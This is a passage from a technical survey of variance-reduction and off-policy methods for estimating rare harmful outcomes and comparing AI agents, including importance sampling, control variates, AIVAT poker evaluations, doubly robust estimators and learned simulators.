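A single request's probability is therefore a poor guide to a model's behaviour in use. The researchers instead used the estimates for 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. If F(x) is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most x, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds x is

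1 − F(x)ⁿ

The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" requests were probably very similar to requests in the first group. Predicting results for entirely new topics would be harder.

All these results are for single responses from models that do not reason before answering. For conversations, Angell and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the ratios over all the turns, but they did not test it. Over a long agent run, its variance would grow exponentially, as with any other product of ratios. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack.

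### Much rarer events

In earlier work on rare outputs, the randomness came from the input instead of the model's choices. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a model's next token would be one particular token, where the true probability was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They studied three small models, with one, two and four layers, at temperature zero. The inputs were random sequences from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of program code. Their importance ratio compares the probabilities of an input under two input distributions, while the model stays the same.

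The researchers obtained reference values from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) runs of the model. With so few runs, ordinary sampling would almost never find the token. Two forms of importance sampling gave the best estimates. Methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs were less accurate, but better than ordinary sampling.

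Importance sampling can succeed only if the tester finds inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. They therefore remain interested in extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues that line of work without importance ratios and finds that the ranking of methods depends on how heavily one penalises different kinds of error.

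Among studies of randomness in the model's own output, the one by Yang and colleagues covers the rarest events. They tested more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 10⁻⁹, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. As before, they sampled from a version of the model more likely to produce the event. For events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ in their most easily verified setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the work of preparing the modified model.

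After that preparation, 128 samples from the smaller model typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the truth in 95% of repeated runs. That is a wide margin, but if the event never occurred in 128 ordinary samples, the rule of three would show only that its probability is below about 2.3%. The main risk is that the modified model undersamples some of the ways the event can happen. The observed weights then look stable even though the estimate is too low, as with the cautious disk-clearing agent.

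*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts sampling effort towards unfinished responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It estimates this likelihood from the model's internal activity, so it too needs access to the model's internals.

### Models that can only be queried

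*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presented RareTrap, a method for models where only the responses are observable. It needs no importance ratios. Like Wu and Hilton, Eshra and colleagues looked for rare inputs, and they measured extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing resources.

The method breaks one rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. The researchers began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens. They made small random changes to those 100 prompts to obtain 900 new ones, rejecting any change whose response fell below 878 tokens. The longest tenth of this second set had at least 1,719 tokens. Repeating the procedure raised the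 threshold to 8,118, and 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. The estimated probability is the product of these shares:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴

This took 3,700 queries. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in that many. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort, the estimated probability was 1.3% after 1,900 queries. In nearly all of these cases, GPT-5.4 used its whole allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

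Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases. In each case, the method's average over five runs fell within the 95% interval from ordinary sampling. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities in these comparisons.

The estimates depend heavily on the source of the prompts. A separate small language model supplied the prompts' tokens, and changing that model altered some estimates by a factor of up to about 100. The prompts did not resemble ordinary requests, and Sonnet's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Using the same source of prompts allows a fair comparison between models, but the estimated probabilities don't predict how often users will encounter the behaviour.

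## Control variates that remove calculable luck

Suppose 100 rollouts of policy B include five deletions without an inspection, instead of the expected three. The observed harm rate will probably be too high. The tester knows how often policy B deletes without inspecting, so they can calculate the size of this bad luck and use a control variate to subtract its likely effect. Unlike importance sampling, this method uses rollouts of the policy being evaluated.

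### The best coefficient

Let C be a quantity measured in each rollout minus its known average, so that C averages zero. The tester replaces each score R with R − λC, where λ is a fixed number. The expected score stays the same for any λ, and the variance becomes

Var(R − λC) = Var(R) − 2λ Cov(R, C) + λ² Var(C)

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best coefficient:

λ* = Cov(R, C) / Var(C)

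At this coefficient, the variance is (1 − ρ²) Var(R), where ρ is the correlation between R and C. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and one of 0.95 removes 90%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds that any coefficient between 0 and 2λ* lowers the variance. A coefficient outside that range raises it.

For policy B, let C be an indicator that equals 1 if the run begins with a deletion and 0 otherwise, minus its known average of 0.03. Then Cov(R, C) is 0.0114, Var(C) is 0.0291 and λ* is 0.39. Using λ* reduces the variance of the harm score from 0.0202 to 0.0158, whereas λ = 1 would raise it to 0.0266. In the 100 rollouts with two extra unchecked deletions, the tester would subtract 0.39 × 2, or about 0.8 percentage points, from the observed harm rate.

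### Correcting every step of a run

A run contains many chance events, and each can have its own correction. Let u be an estimate of the expected score, given what has happened so far. When event e follows history h, the correction is the estimated value after the event minus its average before the event:

C(h, e) = u(h, e) − Σ p(e′ | h) u(h, e′)

The event can be an action by the agent or a response from the environment, as long as the tester knows its probabilities. The tester adds up the corrections over the run and subtracts the total from the score. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, call this method the advantage sum.

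Suppose the estimates are exact and, in one run, policy B deletes at Start and causes harm. The expected harm is 0.0207 before the run, 0.4 after the decision to delete and 1 after the harm. The corrections are therefore 0.4 − 0.0207 and 1 − 0.4, which add up to 1 − 0.0207. Subtracting them from the score of 1 leaves 0.0207. In a harmless run, the corrections add up to −0.0207, and subtracting them from the score of 0 also leaves 0.0207. Every rollout therefore gives 0.0207, the solution of the Bellman equation.

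The table shows the results when the tester uses exact values to correct for only some of the events. The last column gives the number of rollouts of each policy needed to tell the harm rates of A and B apart.

| Corrected events | Variance for policy B | Rollouts of each policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0202 | 6,160 |
| The policy's choices | 0.0158 | 4,650 |
| The environment's responses | 0.0045 | 1,510 |
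| Both | 0 | 1 |

The last row saves nothing in practice, because a tester with exact values has already solved the problem. The third row is more useful. A deletion ends the run, so the values after it are 1 for harm and 0 for success. A tester who knows that an unchecked deletion does harm 40% of the time can record 0.4 for each one, whatever the outcome, and 0.01 for each deletion after an inspection. This requires no value estimates for earlier states.

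Elsewhere the tester must estimate u, and the estimates may be poor. Errors in u do not bias the result, because each correction subtracts the average of the same faulty values, but they can add variance. For example, an estimate that treats every unchecked deletion as certain harm and everything else as harmless gives the same correction as λ = 1 above, which raises the variance by almost a third.

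### AIVAT

Poker players became very interested in such corrections because luck in the cards hides differences in skill. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against the program Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that open a hand). Professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

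*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) presented a method that would have needed far fewer hands. The tester must know the probabilities of the cards and the complete strategy of at least one player, meaning how likely that player is to make each bet with each possible hand. The tester also needs a value estimate of any quality.

AIVAT uses the formula above to correct for the cards and the known player's choices, but not for the choices of an opponent whose strategy is unknown. It also replaces the result of the hand with an average over all the private cards the known player could have held, weighted by how likely that player was to bet the same way with them. The opponent cannot see those cards, so its probability of acting as it did is the same whichever cards the player held. That unknown probability cancels, as the environment's probabilities do in an importance ratio. The weighted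 average is therefore unbiased, and the corrections keep it unbiased because each averages zero.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a toy version of poker, and on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In both tests, the players used the strategy that had produced the value estimates. The table gives the standard deviation of one hand's result, in chips.

| Method | Leduc | No-limit |
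|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 3.51 | 25.96 |
| Correcting for public and private cards | 2.33 | 21.29 |
| Also averaging over possible private cards | 1.93 | 16.07 |
| AIVAT, one strategy known | 0.006 | 8.10 |
| AIVAT, both strategies known | 0.004 | not tested |

Leduc is small enough for nearly perfect value estimates, which remove almost all the noise. For no-limit hold'em, the estimates came from a greatly simplified version of the game, but the standard deviation still fell by 69%, which reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten. The reduction was almost the same against a stronger opponent.

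Another Leduc test used an opponent that called or raised at random, although the value estimates assumed good play. AIVAT lowered the standard deviation from 5.76 to 1.44 when the tester knew just the good player's strategy, but only to 1.78 when the tester knew both players' strategies. When the value estimates are inaccurate, extra corrections can add more noise than they remove.

### Language models at the poker table

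*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., March 2026) applied AIVAT to language models. Each model played 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that plays better than any human. AIVAT uses the program's known strategy, so the benchmark can test models whose action probabilities are hidden.

Before correction, both language models appeared to be beating a superhuman poker program, GPT-5.4 by 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands and Claude Opus 4.6 by 20.9. A strong professional typically wins about 5. After correction, GPT-5.4 was losing by 17.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 20.4. For GPT-5.4, averaging over the program's possible cards lowered the figure from 29.1 to 5.5. Correcting for luck in the deal lowered it by another 9.6, and correcting for luck in the program's choices lowered it by 13.8.

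Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT needs ten times fewer hands. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same benchmark and reports a roughly 30-fold reduction in variance. Both figures may be right, because the reduction seems to depend on how strong the model is. The differences between the models' raw and corrected results indicate how much luck AIVAT removed. Comparing them with the remaining uncertainty suggests a reduction of roughly 30 times for the nine strongest models and 10 times for the six weakest. The calculation is rough, but it fits the Leduc results, because value estimates based on expert play should suit strong players better.

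A 30-fold reduction makes 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 uncorrected ones. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, each configuration would cost $350 to $1,500 instead of $10,500 to $45,000.

The saving made it possible to test PokerSkill, a scaffold that gives a model expert advice suited to each situation. With PokerSkill, GPT-5.5's losses fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1. The improvement is 2.3 times its standard error, which would have been about 18 big blinds without AIVAT, too large to detect the change. Claude Opus 4.7's losses fell by a similar amount, from 17.0 to 8.7, but the standard error of the difference was 7.0, so that improvement could be chance.

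### Value estimates fitted to the results

The proof that the corrections average zero assumes that the tester fixed the value estimates before seeing the results. To show what can happen otherwise, Kim and Sandholm took 10,000 hands played by professionals and Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, and fitted the value estimates to those same hands.

Choosing the estimates to minimise the variance made all 14 players appear to win by more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. Choosing them to produce a particular verdict could make it appear, with overwhelming statistical significance, that each player had won or that each had lost. The estimates had a free parameter for every situation in the data, which was enough to fit almost any conclusion.

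Kim and Sandholm therefore advise testers to fix the value estimates in advance. Testers without earlier data can use cross-fitting, which splits the rollouts into parts and corrects each part with estimates fitted to the others. The same precaution applies to estimating λ.

Cross-fitting prevents this bias but does not guarantee precision. In another test on the Pluribus data, a value model trained on 1,000 hands at a time raised the standard error of Pluribus's win rate from 8.8 to 9.9 big blinds per 100 hands. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain value estimates lowered it to 7.5, at the risk of a small bias. That is a saving of about 27% in hands relative to the raw results. The 43% saving reported in the paper is relative to the value model without this weighting. The original evaluation of Pluribus, which used the program's own action probabilities, had a standard error of 2.5.

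### Corrections for each token

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) treats each token a model writes as a chance event. The model already computes the probability of every possible next token, so the tester can average the estimated values over those tokens with little extra computation.

The gains are greatest when the score depends on a fixed phrase. At each position in a text, the tester can calculate the probability that the phrase would begin there, even if the model wrote something else. Re and colleagues used this method to estimate the frequencies of thousands of phrases in GPT-2's output. For half of the phrases with precise enough results, it needed at most 1.3% of the computing that ordinary sampling would need for the same precision. It also used 4,000 samples to estimate the frequency of each of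 their phrases of seven or more tokens, none of which appeared in four million ordinary samples.

The paper mentions unsafe function calls as another possible target. The method would suit a harm with fixed wording, such as one particular command, but an agent can usually delete a set of files in many ways. The gains are smaller when the score depends on the whole text. The median reduction in variance was 36% for the probability that a detector recognises a hidden watermark, and 12% for the distribution of readability scores, where the researchers had to learn the value estimates from samples. Success on a long agent task probably resembles the readability example more than the phrase counts.

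Re and colleagues also found that a correction using a simple value estimate can raise the variance. It did so for 1.5% of 4,096 prompts when they measured how far models had moved from a reference model. On those prompts, the median variance was 13% above that of ordinary sampling, and fitting λ lowered it to 3% below.

### Which agent benchmarks make chance calculable

Few agent benchmarks have a dealer with known probabilities, but testers control more of the randomness than they usually exploit.

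| Setting | Main sources of chance within a task | What a correction would need |
|---|---|---|
| Poker against a known program | cards, both players' choices | value estimates |
| Frozen Lake and similar simulators | the environment, the agent's choices | value estimates, and action probabilities for the agent's part |
| tau-bench | the simulated customer, the agent's choices | value estimates and samples of alternative messages |
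| SWE-bench | almost entirely the agent's choices | value estimates and samples of alternative actions |
| Live websites | other users, changing pages, the agent's choices | probabilities that nobody knows, except for the agent's part |

In tau-bench, a language model plays the customer. A tester cannot list every message the model might write, but can sample several alternatives at the same point and average their estimated values. These extra messages take little compute because the tester does not continue the conversation after each one. The correction still averages zero, although estimating the average from K alternatives adds variance of Var(u)/K. *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* (2026) uses the same property to evaluate mathematical reasoning. Its control variates are signals generated by language models, and a tester can approximate the averages of these signals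 as closely as needed by sampling.

The same approach could correct for an agent's own choices, even if its token probabilities are hidden. The tester would ask the agent for several candidate next actions, execute only one and estimate the value of each. The value estimates are the obstacle. They must predict, better than chance differences between runs already do, whether a half-finished repair will pass its tests, and nobody has solved a simplified version of programming that could supply them.

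### Sharing random numbers

Pairing two agents on the same tasks removes the noise caused by differences in task difficulty. Giving both agents the same random numbers can also remove some of the noise within each task, and it doesn't require value estimates.

Suppose the same random number between 0 and 1 determines both policies' first action in the disk-clearing example. Policy A deletes if the number is below 0.05, and policy B deletes if it is below 0.03. Both stop if it is above 0.95 and otherwise inspect. If the policies also share the random numbers for later steps, their runs differ only when the first number falls between 0.03 and 0.05, where A deletes and B inspects, so 98% of paired runs are identical. Even if the runs use independent random numbers after they split, about 1,030 pairs of rollouts would be enough to tell the harm rates apart, instead of 6,160. Each policy still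 chooses its actions with the right probabilities, so the estimate of its own harm rate is no more precise than before.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) applies this idea to token sampling. It finds, in theory and experiments, that sharing randomness can reduce the number of samples needed to compare models on benchmarks. When a judge picks the better of two responses, sharing randomness can also change how the models rank.

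Setting the same seed does not guarantee this benefit, because the two agents must also use each random number for the same decision. Their texts soon diverge, as even repeated runs of one agent do, and the shared numbers then apply to unrelated choices.

Poker tournaments have long dealt the same cards twice with the players' positions reversed, which is a form of shared randomness. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the improvement as modest. Each pair of hands counts as only one measurement, and different bets can still lead to very different results from the same cards.

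### Branching from saved states

A tester can also save the state of a run and continue from it several times without rerunning the opening. This reduces the variance that arises after the saved state but not the variance from before it, just as repeating a task reduces prediction noise but not data noise. If the tester continues ten times whenever policy B first reaches Checked and averages the ten scores, the variance per original rollout falls from 0.0202 to 0.0125.

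The estimate is unbiased if the continuations follow the usual probabilities, the decision to branch depends only on what has happened so far, and each original rollout keeps the same total weight however many branches it has.

*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) uses saved states for a different purpose, to find failures in customer-service agents. In its method, DIVERT, a language model reads a finished conversation and picks the customer message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. It then writes three alternatives intended to challenge the agent, and DIVERT continues the conversation with the one least similar to the original.

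On tau-bench's airline tasks, with GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, six ordinary rollouts per task used 1.1 million tokens and found failures in 40 tasks. DIVERT, with two rollouts and four branches per task, used 1.0 million tokens and found failures in 43. The number of failures per 100,000 of the agent's tokens rose from 15.2 to 18.2, so DIVERT needs somewhat fewer tokens to find failures.

These figures do not estimate the agent's true failure rate. Suppose the agent fails 2% of the time when customers send an ordinary message and 60% of the time when they send an unusual one. If 95% of customers send an ordinary message and 5% send an unusual one, the true failure rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9%. A tester who ran equal numbers of conversations with each kind of message would observe a failure rate of 31%. The tester could correct this by weighting the two groups if the 95/5 split were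 known. DIVERT does not provide such probabilities, because it selects messages for their effect and dissimilarity.

The number of tasks with at least one failure does not measure how often failures occur either, since it can only grow as the tester adds runs. The simulated customer may also cause some of the failures. A language-model judge rated 25.3% of customer messages in DIVERT's branches and 28.1% in the original conversations as not fitting the purpose of the task. A tester who finds a serious failure this way still has to estimate how often real customers write such messages, for example from a random sample of past conversations.

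## Doubly robust estimators and learned environment models

Control variates need rollouts of the target policy, the one being evaluated. A tester who has only another policy's logs can reweight them, but the importance weights become useless when runs are long or the policies differ much. With the direct method, the tester avoids weights by fitting a model to the logs and using it to calculate how well the target policy would do. Doubly robust estimators start from the same model and use importance weights to correct its errors.

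### The direct method

One form of the direct method fits a value model Q̂(s, a), which predicts the return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the target policy afterwards. Averaging over the target policy's next action gives the predicted value of a state:

V̂(s) = Σₐ π_e(a | s) Q̂(s, a)

The estimate of the policy's value is V̂ at the starting state. The other form fits a simulator of the environment and runs the target policy inside it. The simplest simulator is a finite Markov chain fitted by counting transitions. For agents that read text, the simulator is usually a neural network.

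Suppose a tester has unlimited logs of policy A from the disk-clearing example and wants to estimate policy B's harm rate. The tester's model leaves out whether the agent has inspected the files, so it gives every deletion the same chance of doing harm. In policy A's logs, 89.7% of runs end in a deletion and 2.85% end in harm, which puts that chance at 3.17%. Policy B deletes in 89.6% of its runs, so the model predicts a harm rate of 2.84%, but the true rate is 2.07%.

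Running more simulations would not correct the error. A million simulated rollouts would give a 95% interval from 2.81% to 2.88%, which is narrow but excludes the true rate. The model also gives a harm rate of 2.85% for policy A, so the difference between the policies disappears. Comparing policy A's overall harm rate with the logs would not reveal the error, because the model reproduces that rate exactly.

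Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the direct method works well when the logs contain every action in every state often enough. In most real problems they don't, so the model has to generalise from similar cases, which introduces bias that is hard to measure from the logs.

### Correcting the model with logged results

Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied a technique from statistics to single decisions, such as which advertisement to show. The estimate from one logged decision is the model's prediction plus a weighted correction:

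V̂(s) + ρ[r − Q̂(s, a)]

Here r is the observed score and ρ is the importance ratio of the logged action. Jiang and Li extended the formula to runs with many steps by treating the rest of the run as the result of the current decision:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ[rₜ + γV_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The ratio ρₜ covers only the action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the disk-clearing example. V_DR is zero after the last step. The tester works backwards from there to V_DR(1), then averages it over all logged rollouts.

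In one rollout of policy A, the agent inspects the files, inspects them again and then deletes successfully. The tester wants to estimate policy B's harm rate and uses the faulty model above. That model predicts a harm rate of 0.03174 for any deletion, 0.02987 from Checked onwards and 0.02843 from Start. Inspecting always leads to Checked, so Q̂ for an inspection is also 0.02987.

| Step | State and action | ρ | Calculation | V_DR |
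|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Checked, delete | 1 | 0.02987 + (0 − 0.03174) | −0.00187 |
| 2 | Checked, inspect | 1 | 0.02987 + (−0.00187 − 0.02987) | −0.00187 |
| 1 | Start, inspect | 1.0222 | 0.02843 + 1.0222 × (−0.00187 − 0.02987) | −0.00401 |

An estimate from one rollout can be below zero, which is impossible for a true harm rate. The average of these estimates over all of policy A's possible rollouts is still correct.

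| Policy A's rollout | Probability | V_DR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes at Start, harm | 2.00% | 0.6094 |
| Deletes at Start, success | 3.00% | 0.0094 |
| Deletes at Checked, harm | 0.85% | 1.0182 |
| Deletes at Checked, success | 83.86% | −0.0040 |
| Stops without deleting | 10.29% | 0.0284 |
| Average | | 0.0207 |

The faulty model therefore causes no bias here, but it slightly raises the variance per rollout, from 0.0156 with importance sampling alone to 0.0159. A correct value model would reduce it to 0.0131.

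### Why one correct half is enough

The proof works backwards through the run. Let V and Q be the target policy's true values. After the last step, V_DR and V are both zero. Assume that V_DR(t+1) is correct on average. Then, for a given state and action, the expression in square brackets averages Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a), the value model's error.

Suppose the ratios are right. Multiplying by ρ turns an average over the behaviour policy's actions into an average over the target policy's actions, so the average of V_DR(t) is

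V̂(s) + Σₐ π_e(a | s)[Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)] = V̂(s) + V(s) − V̂(s) = V(s)

If the value model is right instead, the bracket averages zero for every action, even after multiplication by a wrong ratio. That leaves V̂(s), which equals V(s).

As with control variates, the tester must use cross-fitting or fit the value model to other rollouts. For language agents, V̂(s) is also hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible reply. The tester can estimate it by sampling several replies from the target model, without executing any of them, and averaging their predicted values.

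### When both halves are slightly wrong

If the tester uses estimated ratios ρ̂ in place of the true ratios ρ, the bias from one step is

Σₐ π_b(a | s)[ρ̂(a) − ρ(a)][Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a)]

Each term is a product of two errors, so when both errors are small, the term is much smaller than either. Suppose the tester believes that policy A deletes at Start 6% of the time and inspects 89% of the time, when the true figures are 5% and 90%. The value model is correct except that its harm rate for an unchecked deletion is 0.35 instead of 0.40. The direct method then estimates policy B's harm rate at 1.92%, and importance sampling estimates it at 1.88%. The doubly robust estimate is 2.04%, much closer to the true 2.07%.

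A large error in one component removes this advantage. With the same wrong ratios and the model that ignores inspections, the doubly robust estimate is 1.86%, no better than the importance sampling estimate.

Over many steps the biases add up, and the recursion multiplies each one by the estimated ratios from all earlier steps. If those ratios average 1.05 instead of 1, a bias at step 30 is multiplied by about four.

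### Why long runs remain difficult

The variance grows with the length of the run in a similar way. Jiang and Li show that the value model's error at step t adds a variance that grows with the square of the cumulative ratio up to that point. Suppose, as before, that each step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.2, and that the value model's errors contribute a variance of 0.01 per step before weighting. If the environment adds no randomness, the total over 30 steps is

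0.01 × (1.2³⁰ − 1)/0.2 ≈ 11.8

For an agent that succeeds half the time, ordinary importance sampling would have a variance of about 118 if the weights were unrelated to success. The doubly robust estimator has a tenth of that variance. But rollouts of the target policy itself have a variance of 0.25, so the tester would still need 47 logged rollouts to match the precision of one rollout of the target policy.

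Even a perfect value model has limits. Jiang and Li considered the case where each state is a full history, as it is for most language agents, and the tester assumes nothing else about the environment. They proved that no unbiased estimator can have a variance below

Σₜ E[ρ₁:ₜ₋₁² Var(V(sₜ))]

where ρ₁:ₜ₋₁ is the product of the ratios before step t, and the variance inside the sum comes from the environment's latest response. The doubly robust estimator reaches this bound with a perfect value model, which is where the figure of 0.0131 for the disk example comes from. A perfect model thus removes the noise from the agent's choices but not from the environment's responses. In a sandbox that always responds to a command in the same way, the bound for a single task is zero. But a tester with a perfect value model would already have the answer.

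Jiang and Li's experiments used conventional control problems. In Mountain Car, where a program drives an underpowered car out of a valley, they used 5,000 logged runs of 100 steps. With the best division of the logs between fitting and correction, the doubly robust estimator beat both forms of importance sampling for all four target policies. The task suits the method because the car responds predictably to each action. In a sailing task with random changes, self-normalised importance sampling matched the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

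Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the variance further by accepting a small bias. They divided the weights at each step by their sum, as in self-normalised importance sampling. With a single logged rollout, their estimator is an unbiased estimate of the behaviour policy's value, and it moves towards the target policy's value as rollouts are added. A tester with few logs will therefore tend to underestimate the difference between the new agent and the old one. A second estimator, MAGIC, blends this one with the direct method to minimise the estimated total error. In simulations, its mean squared error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods.

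Thomas and Brunskill also showed that the doubly robust estimator is a control variate. When the behaviour and target policies are the same, every ratio is 1, and the formula becomes the advantage sum for the agent's own choices.

Later variants replace the product of ratios with the state ratios of the marginalised estimator. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines these ratios with a value model, and its estimate is accurate if either the ratios or the value model is accurate. Like the marginalised estimator, it does not avoid the product when the state is the agent's full history.

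### Evidence from single responses

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared these methods on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The behaviour policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The four targets were the same model with a different seed, the same model with a different system prompt, a larger Llama model, and a version that gave deliberately bad answers. GPT-5 scored every response to provide reference values. A judge that cost about a sixteenth as much also scored every response, and the methods ranked the five policies using the cheaper judge's scores and a sample of GPT-5's.

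The direct method here generates new responses from each target policy and predicts GPT-5's scores from those of the cheap judge. It ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly, averaged over many sample sizes. Self-normalised importance sampling, which uses only the logged responses, ordered 38% correctly, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The recorded probabilities were part of the problem. Every weight should be 1 for the copy of the behaviour policy, but its effective sample size was only 26% of the number of responses. The model evidently gave the same text different probabilities when the researchers rescored it. For the other three targets, the effective sample size was below 1% of the number of responses.

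Landesberg and Narayan then replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that depend on the judge's score. The effective sample size rose to between 82% and 99%, but ranking accuracy was still only 47%. They attribute the low accuracy to poor coverage. For each of the three target policies that differed from the behaviour policy, they marked out a region containing 90% of the target's typical responses. Only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell inside it.

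Coverage explains only part of the increase in standard error. By the paper's formula, the shortage of logged responses in the region raises the standard error by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, but the total increase is a factor of 24 to 61. Most of the increase must come from differences in how the two policies' responses are distributed within the region. After smoothing, a high effective sample size means the weights are nearly equal, which doesn't show that the policies overlap. At an effective sample size of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.2 around their average of 1, so the estimate stays close to the average logged score whichever policy is the target.

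The doubly robust estimator ranked 79% of pairs correctly with the raw weights and 94.1% with the smoothed ones, so using the logged responses did not improve on the direct method. Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimator to perform best. They recommend the direct method whenever the tester can generate new responses.

The direct method also failed in one case, overestimating the scores of the policy that gave deliberately bad answers by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers detected this by comparing the predictions with GPT-5's scores on that policy's responses, and they advise collecting 50 to 200 such reference scores for each new policy. The bad policy still ranked last because the error was smaller than the gap between its score and the others'.

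#### Weighting by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces importance ratios with weights based on similarity of meaning. It assumes that people have rated an older model's responses, but that only an automated judge has rated the newer model's. An embedding represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers, which places all the responses in one space. OTROPE then chooses weights for the old responses that minimize how far the weighted collection would have to move to match the new ones. The estimate is the judge's average score for the new responses, plus the weighted average of its errors on the old ones.

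The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in the estimated share of comparisons that people would decide in the target's favour. The unweighted correction adds the judge's average error on the old responses without adjusting for the change of model.

| Target | Importance sampling | Doubly robust | Unweighted correction | OTROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human answers | 26.3 | 12.9 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
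| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.3 | 12.5 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.2 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 1.0 |

Xiang and colleagues repeated each test ten times. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, OTROPE's error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so its 2.2-point lead over the doubly robust estimator could be chance. Its leads on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo are much larger than the noise. Importance sampling's error averaged at least 26 points but varied by less than one point between repetitions, so repeating the evaluation would have made the method look reliable.

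Doubly robust estimation did poorly because, when the policies overlap little, nearly all the ratios in a finite sample are close to zero, and so is the correction. The estimator then gives almost the same answer as the direct method, apart from occasional huge weights. In these tests the researchers also had no token probabilities, so they estimated the ratios with a classifier, and the comparison doesn't show how the estimator would do with exact ratios. With a simpler representation based on word counts, the doubly robust estimator beat OTROPE in one of four comparisons and tied in another.

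OTROPE assumes that the judge makes similar errors on texts with similar meanings. This is plausible for chat responses but riskier for agents' commands. A command that deletes a temporary folder can differ by only a few characters from one that deletes a user's home directory. Liu and colleagues raise the same concern about embeddings of an agent's observations, because two texts that differ only in a negation can have similar embeddings but lead to very different results.

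The methods that did best in both studies also need new responses from the target model. Generating a chat response does no damage, and rating it is the expensive part. But to get an agent's rollouts, the tester must let it act, which evaluation from logs is supposed to avoid. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

### Running an agent inside a learned simulator

Liu and colleagues developed a direct method for multi-step agents, the autoregressive diffusion world model (ADWM), which learns a simulator from logged rollouts and runs the target agent in that simulator. A small network compresses each observation into 64 numbers. A second network converts these into eight vectors that replace words in the agent's input, and the agent chooses an action. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, generates the numbers for the next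 observation. Other parts of the network predict the score and whether the run has ended. The estimate is an average over 32 simulated rollouts in most tests, repeated with five random seeds.

ADWM also steers the simulated observations towards those that would make the target agent likely to take the logged actions. There is an error in the paper's proof that a perfectly fitted model with full steering reproduces the target policy's rollouts exactly. The proof multiplies the probabilities of the logged rollouts by the target policy's action probabilities without dividing by the behaviour policy's. Suppose a search returns page X or page Y equally often, and the target agent would then take the logged next action with probability 0.9 on page X and 0.3 on page Y. If the run ended after that action, full steering would make page X appear 75% of the time instead of 50%, even though a real website's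 response to a search does not depend on what the agent will do next. Steering may still help with ranking, since removing it lowered the rank correlation on WebShop from 0.90 to about 0.3.

#### Ranking results

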